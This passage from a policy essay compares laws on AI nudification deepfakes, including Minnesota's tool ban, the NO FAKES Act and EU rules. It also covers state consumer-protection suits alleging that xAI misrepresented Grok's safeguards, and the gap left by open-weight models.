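The best argument against Minnesota's rule is the case of an actor who wants to use AI to avoid undressing in front of a film crew. The state's answer is that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, which may be enough for most people but doesn't solve the actor's problem. The exemption for technical skill would let her hire a visual effects artist instead, at a higher price. The state overrides her consent because it thinks the tool would mostly be used by people who never ask for consent, and that banning it is easier than checking each user's claim. The same reasoning supports many bans on dangerous products, but it is weaker if companies can verify consent cheaply. Requiring the person depicted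 to confirm her identity on a live video might work for actors and would stop most strangers.

Satirists do badly under either rule unless it has an exception for them. If politicians had an unqualified veto over realistic images of themselves, they could license the flattering ones and suppress the rest. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act and Denmark's proposal both have exceptions for satire and parody. Minnesota's law has none, and the state's lawyers argue that it needs none because it covers only images so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to the person shown. This argument is not fully convincing, because viewers may know that a governor never wrestled and still believe the bare stomach in the image is his. The state's fallback argument is that satirists can use Photoshop, which keeps the joke legal but makes it harder to produce for people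 without the skill.

The tool bans suit the schoolgirl's case because they require nothing from her. The state's brief describes tenth-grade girls who told administrators that boys in their class had made explicit fakes of them and were passing them around. In other schools, boys shared such pictures in the lunchroom, on the bus and in group chats. A removal request does little about a picture on someone else's phone. A right to license her likeness does little for her either, because she does not want to sell it, and it could hurt her if a parent could sign for her. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act sensibly limited licenses for minors to five years and required a court's approval, but no license should count for sexual images of children, and the EU took that position.

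The cases suggest that different uses need different rules. For voices in advertisements and songs, a right to veto the use works, and its owner can be allowed to sell it. For sexual images of children, consent should make no difference. For sexual images of adults, the EU's approach respects consent but makes the company responsible for safeguards. This seems better than Minnesota's approach if regulators can check that the consent is real.

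### When a state enforces a company's promises

Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's companies on November 23, 2026, a route that does not need a new deepfake law. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that the states accuse the companies of disregarding safety as they built and released Grok. Virginia sued SpaceX, X and xAI under its Consumer Protection Act and wants up to $2,500 per violation, according to Blair and Lewis's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). It alleges that the companies misled millions of Virginians about Grok's safeguards.

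Consumer protection laws generally forbid businesses to deceive their customers. A company's claim that its product has strong safeguards, or that it does not allow sexual images of real people, can be deceptive if the company knows the product freely makes such images. The state does not have to show that anyone had a contract with the company or that a particular user read the terms. An acceptable use policy binds users and usually promises them nothing, but under this theory a company can still be liable for the impression it creates. Baltimore made a similar argument in March under its own consumer protection ordinance, treating the company's published rules as misrepresentations (City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026)).

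This also helps with the lemons problem, because it can make false safety promises expensive. The total depends more on how courts count violations than on the maximum of $2,500 for each one. If a court counted each misled account holder as a violation, a million of them would cost up to $2.5 billion. If it counted each misleading statement, ten statements would cost up to $25,000, and the promise would still be cheap to break.

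The theory has two weaknesses. It protects people the company misled, and the woman in a deepfake may never have seen the company's promises. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, described the suit as one for Virginians who "maintain accounts on X" (Virginia Attorney General's Office, *Recent Press Releases*, 2026). Someone who never relied on those promises would benefit only if the court ordered changes that protect everyone. The theory also punishes broken promises, so a company could respond by promising less. A developer that advertised its tool as having no safeguards would have deceived nobody, though a state might still call the product unfair. Minnesota's ban would cover that developer whatever it advertised.

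### What the laws have changed so far

The clearest effect comes from Minnesota. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok's image tools had changed for users in the state before the September ruling. xAI made the change while challenging the law in court, probably because the possible penalties were so large. A state can therefore influence a well-known company that it can identify and fine. People in Minnesota may not have made fewer deepfakes, however, since some may have switched to other tools, and the appeals court's order removed the pressure on xAI two months after the law took effect.

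Minnesota's lawyers argue that older laws have failed, because xAI was still reporting tens of thousands of cases while they were in force. This is weak evidence, since reports also rise when a company looks harder, and nobody knows how many images people would have made without those laws. The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act had applied for less than three months when the state filed its brief, and the EU's ban is only days old.

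Open-weight models are the largest gap. Minnesota could argue that someone who offers such a model for download "allows" users to nudify pictures with it, and the law does mention downloads. But the ban does not seem to reach a man who has the model on his own computer, because he controls it and is not letting any other user do anything. Nor does the EU's ban, if he acts for personal reasons. The TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to him only if he publishes the picture or threatens to. England's offense covers him even if he never shows the image to anyone, but the police have to find out first.

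These laws may still reach most of the people who make such pictures. RAINN told the Minnesota legislature that 16 nudification websites received 200 million visits in the first six months of 2024. Those visitors wanted a website that did the work for them. If authorities closed such sites, some visitors would learn to run a model at home, but schoolboys who make these pictures between classes would find it much harder.
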